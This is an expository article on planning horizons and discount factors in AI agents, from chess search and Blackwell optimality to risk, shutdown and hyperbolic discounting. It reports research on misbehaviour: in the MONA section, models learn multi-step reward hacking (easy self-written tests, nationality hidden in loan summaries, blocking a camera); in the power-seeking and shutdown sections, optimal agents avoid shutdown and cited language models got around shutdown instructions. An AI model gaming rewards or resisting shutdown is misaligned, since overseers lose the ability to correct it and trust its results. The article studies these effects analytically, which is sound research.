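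Research on energy storage defines a long enough horizon in two ways. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines the "effective planning horizon" as the length beyond which further information about the future adds no profit. Hutter's effective horizon is a different quantity, since it depends only on the weights. *How long is long enough?* (2024) uses a stricter concept, the "forecast horizon". A planning horizon is a forecast horizon if the first decisions it leads to are also optimal in the endless problem, whatever prices do after the horizon ends. In the job-or-training problem, six days is not a forecast horizon, because taking the job would be better if the trained wage fell to 0 on day seven.

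### The horizon effect

A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a limited number of moves ahead and then estimates how good each position is, for example by counting the pieces. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, described a basic weakness of this method, which he called the horizon effect. The rule for ending the search can interact with the way the program estimates positions and produce unpredictable errors.

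ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. White has a bishop on a4 that Black's pawns are certain to capture. A human player sees this immediately, but an early program could look only about three half-moves (moves by one side) ahead.

Suppose a chess program playing White counts a pawn as 1 and a bishop as 3. If it makes a quiet move, Black takes the bishop within the search, and the program scores the line at −3. If it instead offers a pawn that Black must take, the search ends before Black can take the bishop, and the program scores the line at −1. The program therefore gives up the pawn, which only delays the loss of the bishop, and faces the same choice on its next move. If it does this twice before losing the bishop, it has lost 5 instead of 3.

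The program estimates the value of what lies beyond the cut-off, but the estimate gives a doomed bishop the same value as any other. The computing magazine Dr. Dobb's describes the problem as evaluating a position before all the exchanges are over. A program can search further while captures are pending, or use an estimate that accounts for trapped pieces.

A good estimate at the cut-off can replace a lot of searching. Suppose the agent adds γᴴ times an estimated continuation value to the total for its first H steps, and the estimate is never wrong by more than ε. The agent may overrate the plan it chooses by up to γᴴε and underrate the best plan by as much, so it loses at most 2γᴴε. With γ = 0.9, reducing ε to a tenth of its size improves this bound as much as searching 22 steps further. The four-day agent in the job-or-training problem needs only a rough estimate. With the same γ, it trains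 if it believes that ending the four days trained is worth at least 0.51 more than ending them untrained, and the true difference is 1.71.

### When a shorter horizon does better

If the agent's model of the world is accurate, a short horizon mainly saves computation. But agents often have to estimate their model from limited experience, and its errors can matter more over a long horizon. In the undiscounted job-or-training problem, an error of 0.1 in the estimated wage after training changes the estimated value of training by 0.2 over a four-day horizon and by 0.8 over a ten-day one.

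*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why this can make a shorter horizon better, even for an agent that cares about the long run. The paper uses two discount factors. One is part of the problem and is used to evaluate plans. The agent uses the other to choose its plan, and lowering it shortens the planning horizon.

They compare planning with an imperfect model to overfitting in statistics. A very flexible curve fitted to a few data points follows the noise and predicts badly. Similarly, the more plans a planner can choose from, the more likely it is to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

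To make this precise, Jiang and colleagues fix the step utilities and count the plans that would be optimal in at least one possible world:

- With γ = 0 and no ties, there is only one, the greedy plan.
- Raising γ never removes a plan from the set.
- With γ close to 1, the set contains at least Aˢ⁻² plans, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states, as long as some states offer a higher step utility than others.

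The second point can be proved by slowing a world down. If a plan is best in some world for γ = 0.5, we can construct a slower version of that world, which at each step stays in the same state with probability 8/9 and otherwise moves as before. An agent with γ = 0.9 ranks all plans in the slower version exactly as an agent with γ = 0.5 ranks them in the original, so the same plan is best in the slower version for γ = 0.9.

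For almost any given plan, Jiang and colleagues construct a world in which that plan is optimal. Following the plan takes the agent to the best state and keeps it there forever, while departing from the plan leaves it in a worse state forever. With a high enough γ, this difference outweighs any immediate reward. For 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans can be optimal.

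They then prove a bound on the agent's loss that has two parts. Write γ′ for the discount factor that measures the true value of a plan. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first part is

(γ′ − γ)/((1 − γ′)(1 − γ))

and comes from planning with too low a γ. It falls to 0 as γ approaches γ′. The second part comes from errors in the model. It rises with γ and with the number of plans that could be optimal, and shrinks as the agent gets more data. An intermediate γ can therefore give the lowest bound, and this γ rises with the amount of data. The bound itself is very loose. With γ′ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, the first part alone is 98, when no plan can lose more than 100. It explains the direction of the effect but can't tell a designer which γ to use.

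In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions, and produced many small data sets for each world by taking random actions. The agent estimated a model from each data set and planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and the researchers judged every plan with γ′ = 0.99. When the data sets contained 5 to 50 runs of 10 steps each, the best planning γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and rose with the amount of data. If we convert γ to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, as some planners do, the agent did best by looking two or three steps ahead, even though its plans were judged over a horizon of 100 steps.

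The same pattern appeared in a planner that knows the rules of its world but can sample only some of the possible futures. On a task lasting hundreds of steps, an intermediate search depth always worked best, and the best depth grew as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

An agent can choose its horizon by cross-validation, which means making plans with one part of the data and testing them on another. In the random worlds, this came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. The test is imperfect because the model estimated from the held-out part also has errors.

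### What later work has found

Lowering the discount factor has the same effect on plans as assuming that the world sometimes jumps to a random state whatever the agent does. An agent that plans with γ = 0.99 but assumes such a jump about half the time chooses as if γ were about 0.5, because the jumps add the same amount to the value of every action. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this kind of equivalence to compare a short horizon with other ways of preventing overfitting. Seen this way, shortening the horizon is a crude form of caution, because it weakens every prediction equally, including those for which the agent has plenty of data.

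*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that the benefit also depends on how evenly the data cover the possible states and how quickly the starting state stops affecting later ones, and notes that a low discount factor is harmful in some settings. In the random worlds of the 2015 experiments, the effect of the starting state fades quickly because each action can lead to half of all the states. A low discount factor does more harm in a world where early training brings benefits for years.

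Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, look for features of a problem that limit the loss from planning over a short horizon when the model is accurate. One is how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next states. Lefebvre and Durand (2024) restate the bound on this loss in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*. If an agent plans with a discount factor of 0.5 when the true one is 0.9, and one action can lead to a completely different state from another, the loss is at most 8 out of a maximum total of 10. If actions shift the probabilities by at most one percentage point in total, the bound falls to about 0.7.

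Lefebvre and Durand study the planning horizon in agents that can't see the full state of the world. In 10,000 random worlds with ten states, they merged states so that the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The less the agent could distinguish, the shorter the horizon it tended to need. An agent that couldn't tell any states apart did best by acting greedily, since its actions had no effect on anything it could respond to later.

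In another experiment, agents were trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the highest discount factor tested, 0.98, worked best. With a little sensor noise, lower discount factors could do better, and with a lot of noise no agent learned the task.

Planners that use learned models of physical movement also do best with moderate horizons. In *HaM-World* (2026), the planner makes a short plan, takes one step, observes the result and plans again. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. With a horizon of 20 steps, planning took three to five times as long as with the standard 6, and performance fell by 9% to 86% on three of the tasks. Similarly, *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that every language model it tested made more mistakes when predicting its next three actions than when predicting only the next one.

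A single horizon may not suit every situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and plans fewer steps ahead where they build up fast. It reports that agents learn much more efficiently this way.

A model that predicts one step accurately may still be poor for making long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on one task. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst of the three for reaching distant goals. This may be because the planner commits to more extreme actions when the model is more accurate. But the versions also differed in how much of the past they used, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations.

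### Agents that can run out of resources

The horizon can also change how an agent treats risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with a budget. Every reward changes the budget, and the agent has to stop if it reaches zero. So if an agent with a budget of 10 incurs a loss of 100, it counts only 10 as its own loss, and someone else has to bear the other 90.

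Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the goodwill of the person it is helping. A satisfied response is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme, deeply detailed one. With one round left and a budget of 10, its options are:

| Answer | Possible results | True expected value | Value to the assistant |
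|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The budget caps the losses of 20 and 100 at 10. The moderate answer is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the extreme one 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so the assistant gives the extreme answer. With one round left, it does so for any budget below 50. Above 50, enough of the loss of 100 would count for it to prefer the moderate answer.

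A longer horizon, by contrast, makes the agent more cautious, because an agent that has to stop loses everything it could have earned later. At a budget of 10, the extreme answer brings 8 more than asking for detail but has a 5% chance of ending the conversation. Asking therefore becomes better only when the future is worth more than 160, which takes more than 20 further rounds at about 7 per round. The true threshold is higher because a satisfied response also builds up the budget faster. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the agent stops choosing the extreme answer at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds.

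Three proven general results describe how the agent's choices depend on its budget and the time left. With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, and the budget it needs for this falls as the end approaches. With a small budget and a long horizon, it picks the action most likely to keep it going, under conditions on how much safer that action is. With a small budget and little time left, it can prefer the action with the best upside and ignore how bad the downside is. The same agent can therefore be cautious early on and reckless near the end, although its designer only told it to maximise its total reward.

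If the principal (the person the agent works for) bears the losses beyond the budget, making the penalty larger doesn't help. At a budget of 10, the assistant treats a loss of 1,000 the same as a loss of 100. Raising the reward for a safe alternative does help. In the last round, the assistant asks for detail if a neutral response is worth more than 9. This works because asking for detail never leads to the responses the extreme answer can produce. If every available action can lead to the outcome the principal fears, no change to the rewards is guaranteed to prevent it.

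The principal may also care about a longer period than the agent plans for, perhaps because long plans take too much computation. The agent then takes risks that the principal would refuse, even if they agree on the value of every outcome. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate how much longer the agent's horizon must be before it switches to a safer action. The required extension is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's current position divided by the difference in survival probability between the two actions. If the safer action reduces the risk of stopping by one percentage point instead of five, the extension must be about five times as long. This is an approximation, and the model assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and has only one resource to manage.

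### Shortening the horizon to prevent exploitation

In the budget example, a longer horizon makes the agent more careful, but it also gives the agent more ways to exploit any flaws in its rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that shortens the horizon over which a training process optimises a system.

The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want, and at least two of the steps are needed to get it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits an early step with the rewards that come later. MONA credits each step only with

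immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. It takes the place of the continuation value in the Bellman equation. The trained system can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea. The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happened afterwards, since the later rewards would then influence the earlier steps again.

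Farquhar and colleagues test the method in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training:

- A language model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary training teaches it to write tests that are correct but too easy. Its measured reward is high, but its code does badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA the measured reward is lower and the code is better.
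- A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan using only the rewritten text. The data are biased so that nationality always predicts the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow does so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training teaches the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it describes the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality makes no difference to the decisions.
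- In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both boxes in for a double reward. With MONA it pushes in one box.

In the loan setting, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty seems to have mattered little. The researchers once accidentally reversed it, rewarding such mentions, and the model still hid the information.

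The grid world shows the effect of the horizon most directly. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which they optimised the agent. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of one step but blocked the camera at longer horizons. When they added noise to the approval, the agent failed at short horizons, behaved as intended at intermediate ones and exploited the camera at long ones. A designer with an unreliable overseer can therefore compensate with a somewhat longer horizon, provided it is still too short for the agent to carry out the exploit.

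The method depends heavily on how the overseer decides what to approve. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed the task after each summary, and approval depended on how well the copy did. The model being trained learned to pass the nationality to the copy, and the exploitation returned.

MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. For this reason, they didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits people could usually still detect and correct. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.

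Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examines what happens when the approval comes from a learned model, as it probably would in practice. He first uses the published data to confirm the original contrast. The ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent exploited it in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. He then trains classifiers to predict whether an action will lead to intended behaviour or to exploitation, and uses the difference between the two predictions as the approval. His best agent never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

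Heath attributes the low figure to insufficient training, since his runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with around a million in the original work. The short training also weakens the evidence for safety, because an agent that hasn't learned to push one box into the hole has had little chance to learn the longer sequence of blocking the camera and pushing in two.

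## How the discount factor changes behaviour

In the job-or-training problem with no end date, an agent that takes the job forever has a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − γ). If it trains first, it gets nothing for two days and 0.9 a day afterwards, for a total of 0.9γ²/(1 − γ). Training first is better when 0.9γ² exceeds 0.5, so γ must be above √(5/9), or about 0.745. Working for a few days before training never beats both of these plans, because its total is a weighted average of theirs.

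For a half-trained agent, the threshold is 5/9, or about 0.556. The two thresholds divide the range of γ into three intervals:

| γ | Untrained agent | Half-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.556 | Job | Job |
| 0.556 to 0.745 | Job | Train |
| Above 0.745 | Train | Train |

An agent must be more patient to choose a longer training course. If training took d days, γ would have to exceed (5/9)^(1/d), which is 0.943 for a ten-day course and 0.994 for a hundred-day one.

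### The best plan for a patient agent

Any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions splits the range of γ into finitely many intervals in this way, each with its own best plan. The last interval reaches all the way up to 1. A plan that is best throughout it is *Blackwell optimal*, after the statistician David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that such a plan always exists. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, outline the usual proof:

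1. For any γ below 1, some plan that looks only at the current state is best from every starting point. There are finitely many such plans.
2. The values of a plan solve a set of linear equations, one for each state. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
3. Two such ratios are either equal for every γ or equal at only finitely many points.
4. With finitely many plans and states, there are finitely many points at which one plan can overtake another. Above the last of them, the ranking no longer changes.

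In the job-or-training problem, the last such point is 0.745. Agents with γ = 0.75 and γ = 0.999 both train straight away, although the first values its plan at about 2 and the second at about 898.

The last switching point depends on the problem, so a designer can't choose one γ that is close enough to 1 for every task. If the number of states is infinite, there may be no last switching point. For example, the bottle of wine that always improves has a different state for every year of its age, and the best time to open it keeps getting later as γ approaches 1. The agent should wait 2 years for γ = 0.9, 30 years for γ = 0.999 and 315 years for γ = 0.99999.

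In a finite problem, multiplying a plan's discounted total by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1 gives the plan's long-run average. A Blackwell optimal plan, which is best for every γ close to 1, therefore also has the highest average. A plan with the highest average isn't always Blackwell optimal, though. If a second two-day course paid 0.1 a day and led to the same wage, taking either course would give an average of 0.9, but only taking the paid one would be Blackwell optimal.

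### Patient agents that care about risk

The proof breaks down for agents that care about risk, because their best action can depend on the step number as well as the state. Pitera and Stettner study agents that rank plans by

(1/θ) × ln(expected e^(θS))

where S is the discounted total and θ is negative for a risk-averse agent. For a given θ, this ranks plans in the same way as an exponential utility function. Discounting shrinks the stakes at later steps, so at step n the agent acts as if its risk parameter were θγⁿ. It gradually stops caring about risk, and the number of plans to compare is no longer finite.

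A recent result recovers part of Blackwell's theorem for the risk-sensitive criterion. If γ is close enough to 1, applying the rule that the best discounted plan uses at step n at every step gives the best possible long-run average under that criterion. How close γ has to be can depend on n. For simplicity, the result is stated for the case where every action can lead from any state to any other, though weaker conditions are reportedly enough.

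One of their examples shows the effect, if we leave out some very small probabilities. At every second step, an agent chooses between two actions. The first gives no reward now and a 50% chance of a reward of 8 at the next step. The second gives 1 now and a 10% chance of 8 at the next step. Without discounting, the first action is worth 4 on average and the second 1.8, so an agent that ignores risk always takes the first. A risk-averse agent with θ = −1 starts with the second, safer action. With γ = 0.99 it switches to the first after about 54 steps, and with γ = 0.999 after about 546. Raising γ can delay the switch past any given step, but for any fixed γ below 1 the agent eventually switches.

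### When more patience reverses a choice twice

Raising γ can switch an agent to the option with later rewards and then, if γ rises further, switch it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small example. An agent at a fork can go left and get 10 at once, or go right and get 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.276 and 0.724, so the agent goes left when γ is below or above that range.

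An agent with γ = 0.1 barely values the 50, so it goes left. With γ = 0.5, the 50 counts for 25 and the loss after it for only 12.5, so the agent goes right. With γ = 0.9, the loss nearly cancels the gain, and the agent goes left again. The right branch is worth 4.5 at both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, so a designer who tested only those two values might wrongly conclude that γ makes no difference.

The unusual size of the rewards doesn't cause the agent to switch branches. If we add two steps with zero reward to the end of the left branch and rescale all the rewards to run from 0 to 1, the left branch becomes 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and the right branch becomes 0.5, 1, 0. The agent still switches at the same two values of γ.

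As γ rises, the preferred branch can switch at most as many times as the step-by-step advantage changes sides. This is because the difference between the two totals is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the differences at each step, and by Descartes' rule of signs it can't have more positive roots than its coefficients have changes of sign. The right branch is 10 behind, then 50 ahead, then 50 behind, so the choice can switch at most twice. Training is behind the job for two days and ahead on every day after that, so there is only one switch. Samiei and colleagues have a second fork of this kind, where the right branch leads to a jackpot of 200 four steps later. Its value of 200γ⁴ overtakes the 10 on the left at a γ of about 0.47, and raising γ further only strengthens the preference for the right branch.

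Lowering γ can make an agent slightly more inclined to explore early on if it values information for its own sake. Normally a lower γ reduces exploration, because the benefits of learning come later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) studies agents that gain value immediately from an observation, minus its cost. For these agents, γ multiplies only the value of what follows, so lowering it leaves the immediate gain unchanged. The effect was small in practice, and performance was similar for γ from 0.9 to 1.

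### How sensitive values are near 1

A constant stream of 1 has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). Moving γ from 0.500 to 0.501 raises this total from 2 to about 2.004, an increase of 0.2%. Moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises it from 100 to 111, an increase of 11%, and multiplies the weight on step 1,000 by about 2.7.

Multiplying totals by 1 − γ keeps the value of a constant stream the same for every γ, but changing γ can still change the agent's choices. For example, an agent might choose between 100 steps worth 1 each with nothing afterwards, and 0.6 at every step forever. On the scale from 0 to 1, the first sequence is worth 1 − γ¹⁰⁰ and the second is worth 0.6. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 lowers the first value from 0.634 to 0.595, so the agent switches to the second sequence.

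Comparing values of 1/(1 − γ) is therefore more informative than comparing values of γ. Samiei and colleagues tested discount factors from 0.5 to 0.998, spaced so that 1/(1 − γ) roughly doubled at each step, and also included γ = 1. They trained agents in grid worlds and judged them mainly by their total undiscounted reward. When 40 rewards lay in two tight clusters, agents with γ = 0.938 did best. When the rewards were more scattered, the best value rose to 0.969. In a task with a single distant goal, values from 0.969 to 0.998 worked best.

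These agents had to learn from experience, so the results depend on how well they learned as well as on which plan each γ makes optimal. An agent with γ = 1 aimed to maximise the same total that the researchers measured, but it often did worse than agents with a lower γ. Learning partly explains this, as it did in the experiments on shortened planning horizons.

### Preference or survival

γ can represent a preference for getting value earlier or the agent's chance of surviving each step, as in the example of the office robot that may break down. If γ is the chance of survival, the agent gets no value once it has stopped, and a γ of 0.99 corresponds to an expected lifetime of 100 steps.

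The discount factor can reflect both a preference for earlier value and the chance of surviving to receive later value. An agent that multiplies value by 0.99 for each step of delay and has a 95% chance of surviving each step should use γ = 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

A designer can easily count the same risk twice. Suppose an agent in the job-or-training problem has a 20% chance of breaking down for good after each day, and has no other reason to prefer earlier value. The designer can leave breakdowns out of the model and set γ to 0.8, or include them and set γ to 1. Either way, on the scale from 0 to 1, training is worth 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.576 and the job is worth 0.5, so the agent chooses training. If the designer includes breakdowns and also sets γ to 0.8, each day counts 0.64 times as much as the day before. Training is then worth 0.9 × 0.64² = 0.369, and the agent wrongly takes the job.

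A constant γ can represent the risk of death only if the agent's actions don't affect that risk. If some actions are more dangerous than others, the model has to include that danger, and γ should cover only the remaining risk.

The two readings also give different values if the agent applies a bounded function to its total. If each step is worth 1, γ = 0.5 and f(S) = S/(1 + S), the discounted total under the preference reading is 2 for certain, and f(2) is 0.667. Under the survival reading, the agent lives for one step with probability 1/2, two steps with probability 1/4, and so on. The expected total is still 2, but the total is uncertain, and the average of f(S) is 0.614.

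### Discounting the reasoning of language models

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, a language model that reaches a correct answer after K tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) gets a reward of γᴷ. The tokens of the final answer don't count towards K, and a separate reward for correct formatting isn't discounted.

The researchers left these out because accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points when they discounted the entire response. The model sometimes dropped the tags that the automatic checker needed, or left zeros off long numbers.

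The theory behind the method uses Blackwell optimality. Write p for a plan's chance of success and L for the average number of steps it takes when it succeeds. For γ close to 1, its discounted value is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, differences in p outweigh any difference in length, so L matters only between plans with equal p. A Blackwell optimal plan therefore has the highest possible chance of success and, among plans with that chance, the shortest successful path.

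With a lower γ, the agent may choose a faster plan that is less likely to succeed. In one of the paper's examples, a quick plan succeeds at the second step with probability p. Two slower plans always succeed, at either the third or the fourth step, and one of them needs the fourth step more often than the other. Without discounting, the agent is indifferent between the slower plans, while any positive γ below 1 makes it prefer the one that is faster on average. But if p is 0.9 and this better plan is equally likely to succeed at the third or the fourth step, an agent with γ below about 0.93 prefers the quick plan.

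The researchers trained four openly available models from 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and compared ordinary training with discounted training for each. They lowered γ as far as they could without losing accuracy on the training problems. When the discounted models would otherwise have trained on less text, the researchers had them produce more answers during training. The table gives the results on new problems.

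| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | −22% |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | −37% |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | −22% |
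| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | −14% |

The first four rows are the strongest evidence, since they average over three training runs and ten evaluations of each. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points, while responses became 13% to 22% shorter. Phi-4's larger gain on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two more correct answers, because that competition has only 30 problems.

Accuracy stayed stable partly because the researchers rejected settings of γ that reduced it in training. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, they lowered γ further and found that accuracy could fall, as the theory predicts.

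### Keeping options open

A patient agent has more reason to care about what it will be able to do later. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) make this precise by asking which actions are best for most reward functions. They define the *power* of a state as the value an agent could achieve from the next step on, averaged over many possible reward functions and normalised with 1 − γ.

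Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hallway. From the hallway, it must go into one of nine rooms and stay there. Each place, including the shutdown state, has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 0.5, its average reward, because the agent can't leave. The hallway has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine draws.

With γ = 0, the agent compares only the hallway with the shutdown state, and each is better half the time. In general, the hallway is better with probability 0.5 + 0.4γ, which is 0.86 for γ = 0.9 and approaches 0.9 as γ approaches 1.

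Turner and colleagues prove two kinds of result. The first holds for every γ but requires a strict symmetry: the possible futures after one action must include a relabelled copy of the possible futures after another. Whenever a reward function favours the action with fewer futures, swapping the rewards between matching states produces a reward function that favours the action with more. So at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the action with more futures as favour the one with fewer. The hallway breaks this symmetry because the agent can stay shut down but can't stay in the hallway.

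Their second kind of result concerns agents that maximise the long-run average. Only the places where such an agent can end up matter, so the hallway no longer counts and the nine rooms are compared with a single shutdown state. The condition that staying on leaves more end states open than shutting down holds in many more environments. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid being shut down. They also conjecture, without proving it, that for γ close to 1, optimal plans tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

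They acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal plans in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and that designers don't pick reward functions at random. Thorstad (2026) emphasises the last point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that an agent maximises the rewards it actually has, so we can't predict what it will do from the number of rearrangements of those rewards that would make it behave differently.

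He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 99 rooms in our example, a very patient agent would choose it about 92% of the time. Either designers can solve the problem by adding rooms, or the agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as being off, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour in the original problem too. I think this is a successful objection to using the theorems to predict what trained systems will do. It doesn't affect the narrower point that options available only later count for more when γ is higher.

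A later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which Thorstad discusses, applies to trained agents. They assume that training fixes an agent's behaviour only in the situations it covers, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. Suppose a reward function favours shutdown in a new situation. If its reward for being shut down is swapped with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, and γ is high enough, shutting down is no longer the best choice. For example, suppose shutdown is worth 0.9 per step and a distant room 0.5, with ten empty steps on the way there. After the swap, going to the room is better if 0.9γ¹⁰ exceeds 0.5, so γ must be above 0.943, the same threshold as for the ten-day course.

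Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because no albino snake appeared in training. Similarly, a system that has learned to honour some requests to shut down may well honour new ones.

### Patience and the shutdown button

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button.

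Suppose an agent earns 0.5 a day at a job and nothing after a shutdown. If it goes to work today, there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off tonight, and no such risk afterwards. It could instead spend n days disabling the shutdown button, without working, and then work forever. As a fraction of the value of working forever from today, going to work is worth 1 − 0.1γ and disabling the button is worth γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the agent won't give up even one day of work to disable the button. With γ = 0.99 it will give up as many as 10 days, and with γ = 0.999 as many as 105.

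Lowering γ limits how much an agent will give up to stay on, but the agent still prefers to stay on. An agent patient enough for a ten-day course, with γ just above 0.943, would already give up a day's work to disable the button. An impatient agent would still disable it if doing so meant giving up almost nothing.

If the agent expected to do better after a shutdown, being more patient would make it give up more to have the button pressed. Thornley's basic theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it plans by backward induction.

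A more patient agent may instead be more willing to stop if, as in Thorstad's objection, it treats a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would do harm. Suppose the agent concludes from a request that continuing is worth 0.5 a day for 20 days and −1 a day forever after, while shutting down is worth 0. On the normalised scale, continuing is worth 0.5 − 1.5γ²⁰, which is negative when γ is above about 0.947. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore continues, while one with γ = 0.99 shuts down. Patience has this effect only if the agent counts the harm as a loss.

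Two sets of experiments with language models provide some evidence about resistance to shutdown, but neither varied a discount factor, so they don't test Thornley's claim about patience. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply removed the resistance completely, which suggests that much of it came from unclear instructions.

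## Discounting that makes agents abandon their plans

An agent is *time-consistent* if its later self, having learned nothing unexpected, still prefers the plan it made earlier. People are often inconsistent in this sense about money. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) repeats the standard example, in which many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer 100 dollars that day to 110 dollars the next.

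A *hyperbolic* discount function produces this reversal. It gives a payment D days away the weight 1/(1 + κD), where κ sets how steeply the weight falls. The table uses κ = 0.2 and counts each dollar as one unit of utility.

| Days until the 100 dollars | Value of the 100 dollars | Value of 110 dollars a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 91.7 |

The agent plans to wait for the 110 dollars, but changes its mind five days before the smaller payment. Delaying a payment by one day lowers its weight by 17% if the payment is due today, but by less than 3% if it is due in 30 days. A 10% larger payment makes up for the small drop but not for the large one.

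With a geometric discount, each extra day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, γ. An agent with γ above 0.909 prefers the 110 dollars however far away the payments are, and an agent with a lower γ always prefers the 100.

Hyperbolic functions became popular because they fit people's answers to questions about delayed rewards. In a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler, people were indifferent between 15 dollars now, 30 dollars in three months, 60 dollars in a year and 100 dollars in three years. The implied yearly discount rates for the three delays are 277%, 139% and 63%, while a geometric discounter would have the same rate for all three.

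### Which weights keep plans stable

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weight of a payment depends only on its delay, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent rule. The dollar example shows why. Suppose an extra day multiplies the weight by a smaller factor at one delay than at another. We can then choose two payments, a day apart, whose ratio lies between the two factors, and the agent will change its mind about them as they approach. The agent avoids this only if every extra day multiplies the weight by the same factor.

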